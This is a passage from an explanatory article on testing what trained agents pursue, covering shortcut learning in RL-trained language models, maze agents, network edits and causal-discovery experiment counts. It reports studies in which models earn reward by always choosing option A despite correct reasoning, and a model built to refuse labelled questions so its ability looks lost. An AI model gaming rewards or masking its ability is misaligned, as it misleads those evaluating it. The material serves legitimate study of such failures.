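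Models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families were trained by reinforcement learning. They earned reward for choosing the correct option and using the required format, but not for the quality of their reasoning. In the biased set, the correct option was always A, so a model could earn full reward either by solving the problems or by always choosing A. A check of the labels would have found no errors, because every rewarded answer was correct.

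In the test, the correct option could be in any position, so the two strategies gave different answers to about three quarters of the questions. Biased training cut Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 82 to 31 per cent and raised the share of questions on which it chose A from 26 to 94 per cent.

Accuracy and the frequency of A answers are both necessary. A model that always answers A gets about 25 per cent right, as does one that can no longer do the maths and guesses at random, but the second model would choose A only about a quarter of the time.

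Comparing the two training sets shows that the position of the answers caused the difference in results. After unbiased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67 per cent of questions correctly and chose A 33 per cent of the time. After biased training on the same questions, it answered 26 per cent correctly and chose A 99 per cent of the time.

The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and low A-rates, even though the shortcut would have earned the biased reward equally well. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine which models pick up the shortcut, so one has to train and test each model.

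Some models still did the maths correctly but answered A. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, but chose A even though $2 was option D. To count such cases, Mishra and colleagues extracted the final number from the model's reasoning and compared it with the right answer. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the right number but chose the wrong option on 29 per cent of the test questions, and Qwen2.5-3B did so on 19 per cent. After unbiased training, this almost never happened.

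When a second language model judged the reasoning, the two biased figures were 43 and 66 per cent. The two methods give very different figures for Qwen2.5-3B, so the true rate is uncertain. But where the reasoning was right, a lack of mathematical ability can't explain the wrong answer.

They also ran a swap test on a question unrelated to maths, which asked the model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 samples when it was option A, but in 0 per cent when they swapped the two options without changing the wording. The model with unbiased training chose killing 4 per cent of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B.

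Without the swap, one might have concluded that biased maths training had given the model a preference for violence. But the result comes from a single question and the most susceptible model. When killing was option A, Qwen2.5-3B chose it only 26 per cent of the time, and most of the larger models hardly ever did.

### Changing one thing in a simulator

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) show in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* that an experimenter using a simulator can reset a run, replay it with the same random numbers and change one thing partway through. The replay is otherwise identical, so any difference in what follows must come from the change.

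In one of their environments, an agent walks down a corridor and turns left or right to find a reward pill. The floor is either grass or sand. One agent trained only on mazes where the floor type always matched the pill's side, and another trained on all four combinations of floor and side. When floor and pill matched, both agents found the pill about 99 per cent of the time.

The experimenters then moved the pill at random, whatever the floor. The broadly trained agent still went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. For the narrowly trained agent, the figure was 0.536. They calculated it by averaging over the two floors:

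```
P(left | do(pill on left)) =
      P(left | pill on left, grass) × P(grass)
    + P(left | pill on left, sand)  × P(sand)
```

Here "do" marks an intervention, meaning that the experimenter put the pill there. If an agent follows only the floor, one of the two conditional probabilities is about 1 and the other is about 0. Each floor appears half the time, so the result is about 0.5. A result of 0.536 therefore means that the agent almost ignored the pill and the floor happened to lead it to the pill in about half the mazes, not that it weakly preferred the pill. Changing the floor confirmed this, because the narrowly trained agent's choice followed the floor about 99 per cent of the time.

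Another test shows why intervening mid-run can help. The floor at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way to turn at the end. Two agents, one with internal memory and one without, both nearly always turned correctly. When the experimenters pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along, the agent with memory still turned correctly 99.6 per cent of the time. The agent without memory did so only 10.7 or 0.4 per cent of the time, depending on the floor, because it had been using the nearest wall as a reminder.

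Déletang and colleagues also tested whether an agent would collect a key it did not need. This agent had trained only with a locked door between it and the reward. When the door was open, it still fetched the key 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for an agent that had trained with the door sometimes open. The first agent may have come to value keys for their own sake, or it may have learned a fixed routine of key first, reward second. Moving the key farther away could help distinguish these explanations. An agent that values the key only a little should leave it behind when fetching it requires a long enough detour.

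This control helps only if the experimenter thinks to test the floor. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that the floor was easy to spot in such a small maze, and that finding the right hypotheses will usually take ingenuity and a lot of work.

### Changing the network instead of the maze

Researchers can also intervene inside the agent instead of changing its environment. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) did this with a network that Koch and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

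Mini and colleagues first looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after allowing for the number of steps.

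That finding complicates tests of how far the agent will walk for the cheese, because moving the cheese usually changes both the walking distance and the straight-line distance. To vary only the walking distance, an experimenter could leave the cheese where it is and add walls that force a detour.

Then they looked inside the network. About halfway through its calculations, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They inspected these grids and found eleven channels in which high numbers marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in those channels with ones recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

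Mini and colleagues could even steer the agent by changing one number out of 32,768. When they set a single point in one of the channels to a high value, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

These interventions don't change the maze, so a new wall or a shorter path can't explain the new route. They may also help distinguish indifference from incompetence. If an agent walks past the cheese while the channels still mark the right square, it probably isn't failing to detect the cheese.

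But a network may represent an object's position without pursuing the object, since an agent that avoided cheese would also need to represent the cheese's position. The steering experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a goal than the map alone, though still incomplete. Moving the real cheese changed the agent's route more reliably than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. The 11 per cent figure suggests that the channels carry some information besides its position.

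Mini and colleagues also recorded the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent seek cheese less, but adding it had no effect. An edit can also produce internal activity that no real maze would, so the agent's response may be a poor guide to its behavior in use. For these reasons, it makes sense to also check any conclusion drawn from the network's internals by moving the cheese.

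### How these tests go wrong

A common fault is to change two features at once. Koch and colleagues found that their maze agents favoured colour over shape. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce a version of this test with a yellow gem and a red line, they noticed that the game shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about 50 per cent of the time and gems about 20 per cent. The two objects therefore differed in visibility as well as in colour and shape.

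They redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained new agents to reach a yellow line. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. The reason seems to be that computers store yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel. An agent that uses the green channel can see a green line but may miss a red one. "Colour or shape" was therefore the wrong pair of candidate goals for many of these agents, and which channel an agent used could depend on the random seed for its training alone.

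The multiple-choice study has a smaller ambiguity of this kind. Option A always came first, so a model that often chooses A may have learned to choose the letter A or to choose whatever comes first. Labelling the first option D and the last one A would distinguish the two.

A test can also be so unfamiliar that the agent fails at everything. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents took much longer to reach any object when the line was blue, probably because yellow contains no blue, so they had never needed the blue channel. One precaution is to run a control that is just as unfamiliar but in which the goals agree. For the mouse, that could mean putting the cheese back on the dish in the new maze. If the mouse can't find them there, its failure to reach the cheese in the conflict test is weak evidence about its goal.

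An agent can, however, score zero on a task it is still able to do. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model to behave in one of two ways. It either answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, or did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from their labels. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 per cent and cut accuracy on the B questions from 40 per cent to zero, because the model now refused every one. Without a record of the refusals, the zero would have looked like a total loss of ability.

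Finally, experimenters may generalise from a single layout. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in a square room where the reward was always in the south. It collected the reward 98.6 per cent of the time there, but 71.1 per cent when the reward was in the west, 50.7 per cent in the east and 23 per cent in the north. A tester who tried only the south would have thought the agent could find the reward anywhere.

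The same can happen with a change of subject. Mishra and colleagues trained their biased models for 200 more steps on the unbiased maths questions. Some recovered almost completely on maths, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84 per cent of 50 questions from other subjects, such as biology and logic.

In Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept one maze fixed and put the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn. Some agents that usually found the cheese did badly when it was on certain squares. A tester who tried only one square could have picked one of those and rejected a mostly sound agent, or missed them all and passed a flawed one.

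## How many interventions reveal a causal graph

The tests described so far changed one or two features that someone already suspected. But an environment may have dozens of features that could affect the agent and one another, and the experimenter may not know which do. *Active causal discovery* is the study of how to find every arrow in a causal graph with as few experiments as possible. Researchers developed it for subjects such as gene regulation, not for trained agents, so applying it to goals is an extrapolation. An arrow from the coin's position to the agent's path would show that the agent responds to the coin, but not whether it seeks the coin or avoids it.

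### The problem and its usual assumptions

Suppose an experimenter can measure all N variables and randomise any of them. Randomising a variable removes the arrows into it, as placing the coin at random did in CoinRun. In each experiment, the experimenter randomises a chosen set of variables independently of one another and records the values of the rest. The aim is to determine every arrow, whatever the graph is.

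Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments this takes under the following assumptions:

- There are no latent variables, so nothing unrecorded affects two or more of the recorded variables.
- There are no feedback cycles, so no variable affects itself by way of others.
- There is no selection bias, so whether a run enters the data does not depend on what happened in it.
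- The number of trials is unlimited, so the experimenter knows exactly which variables are statistically independent.
- Variables are independent only when the graph makes them so, and not because two opposite effects happen to cancel out. This assumption is called *faithfulness*.

They also warn that the results do not apply if the data come from systems with different graphs. Two agents trained with different random seeds may have learned different goals, so an experimenter should analyse each agent's runs separately.

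### Why observation leaves several graphs

Suppose a warehouse robot's battery charge affects its speed, and its speed affects the temperature of its motor. Charge and temperature will then be correlated overall, but not among runs at the same speed. Two other graphs predict the same pattern:

```
charge → speed → temperature    a low battery slows the robot; speed heats the motor
charge ← speed → temperature    speed drains the battery and heats the motor
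charge ← speed ← temperature    a hot motor slows the robot; slow driving saves charge
```

The robot is an invented example, but Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2019) explain the problem with the same three graphs in *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*. Graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*, and no amount of observation can tell them apart without further assumptions. The graph charge → speed ← temperature is not in the same class as the other three, because it would make charge and temperature independent overall but related among runs at the same speed.

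Two graphs without cycles are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same *v-structures*, which are places where two unlinked variables both point to a third. If every variable is linked to every other, there are no v-structures, so observation reveals no directions. Sixteen such variables could have any of 16! (about 21 trillion) causal orders.

Ordinary CoinRun is harder still, because it violates faithfulness. Once we know where a level ends, the coin's position adds no information, so the agent's path appears not to depend on the coin. Likewise, once we know the coin's position, the path appears not to depend on where the level ends. An analysis based on these independences could conclude that neither affects the path. The counts below assume that no two variables determine each other in this way.

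### What one experiment reveals about two variables

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines distinguish three kinds of test that an experiment can provide for a pair of variables, X and Y:

| Test | What the experimenter randomises | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Directional | X but not Y | Whether X directly affects Y. If not, Y may affect X, or they may be unlinked. |
| Adjacency | Neither | Whether X and Y are linked, but in the worst case not in which direction |
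| Zero-information | Both | Nothing about the link between them |

Every pair of variables therefore needs either a directional test each way, or one directional test and one adjacency test. *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2013) explains that this requirement is exact. If a set of experiments doesn't meet it for some pair, there is a graph that those experiments cannot identify.

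Suppose the robot's true graph is charge → speed → temperature. The experimenter first heats and cools the motor at random. Neither charge nor speed responds, but they remain correlated. The experimenter then sets the speed at random. Temperature responds, so speed affects temperature. Charge does not respond, so its correlation with speed in the first experiment must mean that charge affects speed. Charge and temperature are also uncorrelated in the second experiment, so there is no direct arrow between them.

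Randomising the charge first would have revealed the whole graph in one experiment, but the experimenter had no way to know that. The counts that follow are for the worst case, in which the experimenter makes no such lucky choice.

### Randomising one variable at a time

If each experiment randomises a single variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for any graph with N variables, where N is more than two, so 15 experiments are enough for 16 variables. The experimenter randomises every variable but one, each in its own experiment. This provides a directional test each way between any two of the randomised variables. Between the variable left out and each of the others, it provides one directional test, and an adjacency test whenever the experimenter randomises a third variable.

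In the worst case, 16 variables require 15 experiments. Suppose all the variables are linked, and the experimenter happens to start with the last one in the causal order. It affects none of the others, so their order remains unknown. If the same thing happens in each of the first 14 experiments, the order of the remaining two variables is still unknown, and the experimenter needs a fifteenth. Choosing each variable based on earlier results does not reduce this worst-case number.

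### Giving each variable a binary code

Randomising several variables at once is much more efficient. An experiment that randomises K of the N variables provides K(N − K) directional tests, which is largest when K is half of N. With 16 variables, randomising 8 gives directional tests for 64 of the 120 pairs.

To cover all the pairs, the experimenter can give each variable a different binary code and let experiment i randomise the variables whose i-th digit is 1. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so the experiment for that digit randomises one of the two variables but not the other. The sets of variables randomised in these experiments form a *separating system*. Hyttinen and colleagues trace the method to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, who described it in 1961.

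With eight variables, the codes could be A = 000, B = 001, C = 010, D = 011, E = 100, F = 101, G = 110 and H = 111. The experiments are then:

| Experiment | Randomises | Only observes | Pairs it is the first to separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, F, G, H | A, B, C, D | 16: each of E, F, G and H from each of A, B, C and D |
| 2 | C, D, G, H | A, B, E, F | 8: C and D from A and B; G and H from E and F |
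| 3 | B, D, F, H | A, C, E, G | 4: A from B, C from D, E from F, G from H |

Together these cover all 28 pairs, but the experimenter has randomised H every time. If H turns out not to affect A, then A may affect H, or the two may be unlinked. The same problem arises for each of the seven pairs that include H. A fourth experiment, in which the experimenter observes without randomising anything, solves it by testing every pair for adjacency.

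With only seven variables, the experimenter can leave out the code 111 and does not need the additional experiment. For any two of the remaining codes, either each has a 1 where the other has a 0, which gives a directional test each way, or both have a 0 in the same digit, which gives an adjacency test.

Eberhardt and colleagues state the result as log₂(N) + 1 experiments for N variables. The exact number is ⌊log₂(N)⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. So 8 to 15 variables take 4 experiments, 16 to 31 take 5, and a million take 20.

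This number is also necessary in the worst case. Suppose again that every variable is linked to every other. Each experiment divides the variables into those it randomises and those it does not, and the order within each group can remain unknown. One of the groups contains at least half the variables, so each experiment can at best halve the largest group whose order is unknown. Shrinking that group from 16 variables to 1 takes four experiments, and the adjacency tests take a fifth.

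### When an experiment can change only a few things

Randomising half the variables at once may be impractical. A robot can drive with a random battery charge and a random load, but randomising eight things at once may stop it from working at all. For a limit of k variables per experiment, with k less than half of N, Eberhardt and colleagues give the number of experiments as:

```
(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k)
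```

For N = 16 and k = 4, this is 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. The experimenter divides the variables into four groups of four and randomises three of the groups, one per experiment. These experiments provide a directional test for every pair from different groups and an adjacency test for every pair. The pairs within each group still need directional tests, which take two experiments per group, randomising two of its four variables each time. Each experiment can randomise four variables and so test two groups at once, which means all four groups take four more experiments.

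Eberhardt and colleagues also state that this number is necessary in the worst case, but here 6 experiments are enough. An experimenter can arrange the 16 variables in a four-by-four grid, then randomise three of the rows and three of the columns, one per experiment. Two variables in different rows get a directional test from a row experiment, and two in the same row get one from a column experiment. Every pair also gets an adjacency test, because two variables occupy at most two of the three randomised rows, so at least one row experiment randomises neither.

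The general version of this design needs at most (N/k − 1) × log(N) experiments, with the logarithm taken to base N/k and both factors rounded up. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2015) cites this bound from earlier work on separating systems.

Five experiments would be too few for 16 variables. If each experiment can randomise at most four variables, five experiments allow at most 20 randomisations in total. To separate every pair, each variable must be randomised in a different combination of experiments. That requires at least 25 randomisations, with one variable never randomised, five randomised once and ten randomised twice.

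The designs for 16 variables compare as follows:

| Limit per experiment | Experiments | Interventions in total |
|---|---|---|
| One variable | 15 | 15 |
| Four variables, by the 2005 formula | 7 | 28 |
| Four variables, by the grid | 6 | 24 |
| No limit | 5 | 32 |

The design in the last row uses the fewest experiments but the most interventions. It is the best choice if building each altered environment takes a week, but the worst if most of the work is controlling each variable.

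Shanmugam and colleagues proved that a strategy that makes no random choices needs a separating system in the worst case, even if it adapts to earlier results. They proved a weaker lower bound for strategies that can both adapt and choose at random. These need at least n/(2k) experiments if every pair of the n variables is linked, which is 2 in this example.

One way to see this is to pair the first variable in the causal order with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The arrow between two neighbours in the order does not follow from the other arrows, so the experimenter has to randomise one of the two without the other. There are n/2 pairs, so the experimenter must randomise at least n/2 variables, at most k at a time.

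### When observation has already found the links

Most graphs link only some pairs of variables. If observation has shown which pairs are linked, the experimenter only needs to separate the linked pairs whose direction is still unknown. *Adaptive Online Experimental Design for Causal Discovery* (2024) calls a collection of sets that does this a *graph separating system*.

An experimenter can build one by colouring the variables so that no two linked variables share a colour, ignoring links whose direction is already known. Each colour, instead of each variable, then gets a binary code. The smallest number of colours that works is the graph's *chromatic number*, χ, and the number of further experiments is log₂(χ), rounded up.

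Hauser and Bühlmann (2012), in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*, proved that this number is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. They express it using the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another. In the graphs that remain unresolved after observation, this size equals the chromatic number, which is the fewest colours needed to give linked variables different colours. Finding such a colouring can be very hard in general, but a fast method exists for these graphs.

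If 16 variables form a chain, with each linked only to its neighbours, two colours are enough. The experimenter can then determine every direction in one experiment by randomising every second variable. If all 16 are linked to each other, they need 16 colours, and the experimenter needs four experiments after observation. Including the observation, this matches the earlier total of 5.

Limiting how many variables each experiment can randomise may increase the number of experiments needed, even when few colours are needed. Suppose the 16 variables form eight separate linked pairs. Two colours are enough, and one experiment could randomise one variable from each pair. With a limit of four variables per experiment, this takes two experiments, and with a limit of one, it takes eight.

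Hauser and Bühlmann tested their method on 4,000 random graphs with 10 to 40 variables. With unlimited data, it clearly needed the fewest experiments. But it randomised slightly more variables in total than a simple rule that picked one variable at random from those with unresolved links.

All these counts also assume that the experimenter wants to find every arrow and starts without knowing any of their directions. Someone studying an agent usually knows some directions already, for example that the coin's starting position cannot depend on the agent's later path. They may also only care about the arrows into the agent's behaviour, and finding just those can take far fewer experiments.

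### Choosing variables at random

Instead of designing a separating system, an experimenter could toss a coin for each variable to decide whether to intervene on it in a given experiment. Each experiment would then separate a given pair with probability 1/2, so after m experiments the expected number of unseparated pairs among 16 variables is 120/2ᵐ. Twelve random experiments would leave about 0.03 unseparated pairs on average, so they would separate every pair at least 97 per cent of the time, whereas a binary code is certain to separate every pair in four experiments.

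*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies a different way of choosing at random which variables to randomise. Each variable has the same probability, p, of being chosen, and each experiment randomises only one variable. The paper gives upper limits on the average share of arrows that would be assigned the wrong direction, but not the number of experiments needed to recover the whole graph.

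An arrow can come out wrong only if the experimenter randomised neither of the variables it joins, which has probability (1 − p)². In *scale-free* graphs, where a few variables have very many links, the average share of wrong arrows is therefore at most 25 per cent if p is one half and about 6 per cent if p is three quarters. In dense graphs, evidence from other variables also helps. With 100 variables, half of all possible arrows present and p equal to one half, the limit is about 2 per cent.

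That would take around 50 experiments, compared with 99 to guarantee every arrow by randomising one variable at a time. A 2 per cent error rate may be acceptable for a map of thousands of genes, but it is less reassuring if the wrong arrows could include the one from the proxy to the agent's behaviour. The limits also apply to the best-scoring causal order, which no known fast algorithm is guaranteed to find.

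### When variables form loops

The warehouse robot's battery charge and speed may affect each other. If the experimenter records both every second, the graph has no cycle, because the charge at one moment affects the speed at the next. But if the data contain only one average of each per run, the graph needs arrows in both directions.

Mokhtarian, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2022) show in *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* that if a causal graph has cycles, observation may not even reveal which variables are linked, and randomising a variable may not determine the direction of all its links. The number of experiments needed then depends on the size of the largest *strongly connected component*, a set of variables that all affect one another, directly or through others.

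If this set has s variables, then in the worst case at least s experiments are necessary, and at least one of them must randomise s − 1 variables. Roughly, to find out which members of the set directly affect one variable, the experimenter has to randomise all the others, so that none can affect it indirectly through another. Mokhtarian and colleagues' design takes at most 2 × log₂(χ) + s experiments, where the logarithm is rounded up and χ is the chromatic number of the graph of links that are still possible after observation. If χ is 16 and the largest set has five variables, the design takes at most 13 experiments.

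Stronger assumptions reduce the number of experiments needed. If each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise, the experimenter only needs to test every pair of variables in both directions. According to Hyttinen and colleagues, 100 variables then take 9 experiments, compared with 7 for an ordinary separating system. Their formula gives 6 experiments for 16 variables. These designs work even when there are cycles and latent variables.

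Sharifian, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2025), in *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models*, add the assumption that the noise does not follow a bell curve, except perhaps for one variable, but do not allow latent variables. Under these conditions, observation alone identifies any graph without cycles. If there are cycles, observation leaves open which way they run. (Reversing a cycle also changes where arrows from outside enter it.)

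Randomising one variable reveals all its direct causes and settles the direction of any cycle that variable belongs to. The experimenter therefore has to randomise at least one variable in every cycle. The smallest set of variables that includes at least one from each cycle is the *minimum feedback vertex set*, and its size is the lower bound on the number of single-variable experiments. For example, one experiment is enough for two cycles that both pass through the robot's speed, while two separate cycles need two.

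An experimenter who doesn't know the graph can't work out this set in advance, so Sharifian and colleagues' method picks each variable based on earlier results. In simulations, it came close to the lower bound. Under these assumptions, a single cycle of five variables takes one experiment. Without them, five variables that all affect one another can take at least five.

However, the assumption of weighted sums is doubtful for an agent that chooses between goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese until the dish is nearer, then switches to the dish, is not adding up the two distances to decide where to go. Sharifian and colleagues suggest their approach could extend to non-linear systems, but their guarantees and simulations are for linear ones.

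## How many tests separate a list of candidate goals

To find out what an agent is pursuing, an experimenter can treat features of the environment, such as where the coin lies and where the level ends, as variables in a causal graph, with the agent's choice as the outcome. The experimenter then needs to find only the arrows into that outcome, not the whole graph. This translation is an inference, and the arrows alone may not identify the goal, since an agent's choice may depend on a feature that the agent isn't pursuing.

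### Looking only for the causes of one outcome

Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*, study how many experiments it takes to find the direction of a chosen set of links in a causal graph when the rest of the graph doesn't matter. They assume faithfulness, no latent variables and unlimited trials. Randomising each variable in a set, one at a time, is always enough if the set includes at least one end of every chosen link. They also prove that for some graphs no strategy can guarantee success with fewer single-variable experiments than there are variables in the smallest such set.

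An experimenter can find the direction of every link between a feature and the agent's choice by randomizing only the choice, because each of these links has the choice at one end. Suppose a warehouse robot's turns are correlated with the position of a parcel and with the noise of its motor. If the experimenter makes the robot turn at random, the noise changes with the turns, so it is an effect of turning. The parcel's position does not change, so it must be a cause.

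That one experiment works only if observation has already shown which features are linked to the choice, and in ordinary CoinRun observation can't show this. For features fixed before the agent moves, the direction of any causal link is obvious anyway. We still don't know which of these features are causes, and finding out requires changing them.

Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning*, present an algorithm that searches for the direct causes of a single outcome by changing one variable at a time. The outcome in the paper is a reward that a learner tries to maximise. For goal identification, it would be the agent's choice. The algorithm picks a candidate at random, changes it and checks which variables respond. If the outcome responds, the direct cause is either the changed variable or something it affects. If not, the algorithm discards that variable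 and everything it affects.

Konobeev and colleagues' formula gives the average number of variables the algorithm has to change when there is exactly one direct cause. In a chain of 1,000 variables, the average is at most about 14, wherever the cause lies. If the 1,000 variables do not affect one another, it is about 500. Konobeev and colleagues prove that no method limited to changing one variable at a time can achieve a lower average than the formula gives.

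Goal tests usually resemble the second case, because an experimenter who places each object independently removes the arrows between the objects. For eight objects, the average would be 4.5 tests, and lowering that average requires changing several objects in the same test.

A partial search saves less work when there are latent variables. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024) shows that a learner looking for the best intervention must then find the outcome's indirect causes as well as its direct ones, and must detect some but not all of the latent variables. If an outcome has eight direct causes that do not affect one another, the learner must check between 8 and 36 pairs of variables for a latent common cause.

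### Goals, means and cues

Déletang and colleagues' narrowly trained agent used the floor as a cue for which way to turn, but it was not trying to obtain grass or sand. By contrast, an agent that fetches a key to open a door does pursue the key, though only as a means.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect that outcome and the outcome can affect what the agent values. These conditions can rule out cues and side effects. The floor fails the first condition because it is fixed before the agent moves.

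For outcomes that the agent can affect, Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. Someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an ordinarily trained CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for the agent to go there. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its behaviour.

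They also tried this on GPT-4, a language model, by adding a sentence to the user's message. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 said to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By their definition, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get an ambulance there.

In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence also made it more obvious that the text was about explosives, so the intervention changed more than the outcome it was supposed to guarantee.

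Guaranteeing an outcome does not show whether an agent wants it as a means or as a goal. A robot sent for coffee will skip the trip for beans if the beans are already there, even though it values them only for the coffee. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) separate the two in *Discovering Agents* by removing an outcome's consequences. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Cheese is on the right-hand square with 90 per cent probability and otherwise on the left. If the mouse knows that the ice or the cheese's usual place has changed, it will adapt.

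If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice. This shows that it valued being in a particular square only as a means to getting the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further consequences to remove, so Kenton and colleagues classify it as something the mouse values for its own sake.

Their basic procedure tests whether changing one variable affects another while holding the rest fixed, and repeats this for every ordered pair. The mouse example has three variables and a rule governing each. The rules count as variables too, so there are six in total and 30 ordered pairs to test. In principle, each pair has to be tested under every combination of the other variables' settings. They note that more efficient methods exist.

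The mouse also has to learn about each change, for instance over repeated trials. Most trained reinforcement-learning policies no longer learn, so they would not adapt, which is why Kenton and colleagues count the training process as part of the agent. Someone testing a finished policy can only use changes that the policy can observe during a run. Déletang and colleagues' open door was such a change, because it was visible and made the key unnecessary.

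### Eight goals, three tests

Suppose the list now contains only goals, exactly one of them is true, and the experimenter runs enough trials to be sure of the result of each test. Two rival goals then need one clean conflict test. For a longer list, counting gives a minimum. If each test has m distinguishable outcomes, t tests can produce at most mᵗ different series of results. With fewer series than goals, at least two goals would lead to the same series, so k goals require

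```
t ≥ log_m(k), rounded up to a whole number
```

Separating eight goals takes at least log₂(8) = 3 two-way tests. The following invented design uses only three by giving each object a binary code, as in a separating system. In every test, the experimenter puts four objects in the left room and four in the right room, and the agent can enter only one room.

| If the goal is the | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
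|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Left | Left | Left |
| Gem | Left | Left | Right |
| Key | Left | Right | Left |
| Star | Left | Right | Right |
| Bell | Right | Left | Left |
| Lamp | Right | Left | Right |
| Ball | Right | Right | Left |
| Cup | Right | Right | Right |

An agent that goes right, then left, then right is pursuing the lamp. A causal graph with eight variables needed a fourth experiment, but three are enough here because the experimenter already knows that the objects do not affect one another and that one of them is the goal.

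If that second assumption might be false, three tests are too few. An agent that always turns left would look like a coin-seeker, and one that always turns right would look like a cup-seeker. These two bring the list to ten candidates, and log₂(10) rounds up to 4. The fourth test can be a swap test, which repeats the first with the rooms exchanged.

The more outcomes each test can have, the fewer tests it takes. With three rooms, two tests can separate up to nine goals. With eight rooms and one object in each, one test can separate up to eight goals, but the builder must make all eight rooms equally easy to reach.

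The minimum also depends on the experimenter being able to divide the list freely. If each test can only compare one suspected goal with all the rest (for example, because the experimenter can move only one object at a time), telling eight goals apart takes up to seven tests.

By this count, the 24 objects in Brown and Young's mazes would have needed five two-way tests instead of 276 if each agent had valued one object and been indifferent to the rest. But the agents valued objects to different degrees, so this count doesn't apply to them.

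### When goals combine

Let an agent value four objects, A, B, C and D, at 3, 3, 5 and 0. It collects everything in the room it enters, and it chooses the room with the higher total. A binary code for four objects gives two tests:

| Test | Left room | Right room | Agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B, worth 6 | C and D, worth 5 | Left |
| 2 | A and C, worth 8 | B and D, worth 3 | Left |

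C is the agent's strongest single goal, but the agent passed it up in the first test because two weaker goals were together in the other room. Only A was on the left both times, so an experimenter who assumes a single goal will conclude that the agent wants A. Nothing in the results reveals this mistake, and more trials would repeat it.

The remedies all take more tests:

| Remedy | Tests for 4 objects | Tests for 8 objects | What it reveals |
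|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, with two objects at a time | 3 | 7 | The strongest single goal |
| Every pair of objects | 6 | 28 | The full ranking, and whether the choices are consistent |
| Price tests against one reference object | 3 series | 7 series | How much each object is worth relative to the reference |
| Every combination, against a fixed alternative | 15 | 255 | Which combinations outweigh the alternative, even if values do not simply add up |

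In the knockout, the agent chooses between two objects, and the one it chooses is then paired with the next object. This works only if the agent's preferences are consistent, so that an agent that prefers C to A and A to D also prefers C to D. An experimenter could instead keep the binary code and then compare the apparent winner with each rival, but for eight objects this takes 3 + 7 = 10 tests. If combined goals seem likely, starting with the knockout is better.

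Testing objects two at a time can miss objects that matter only in combination. Ward and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. None of these benefits alone would persuade her, so an experimenter who offered them one at a time would conclude that she cared about none of them. Likewise, a key and a chest may be worth something only together.

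Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the agent change its behaviour. They acknowledge that checking every possible set is infeasible. Even eight outcomes form 255 non-empty sets.

### When several features matter

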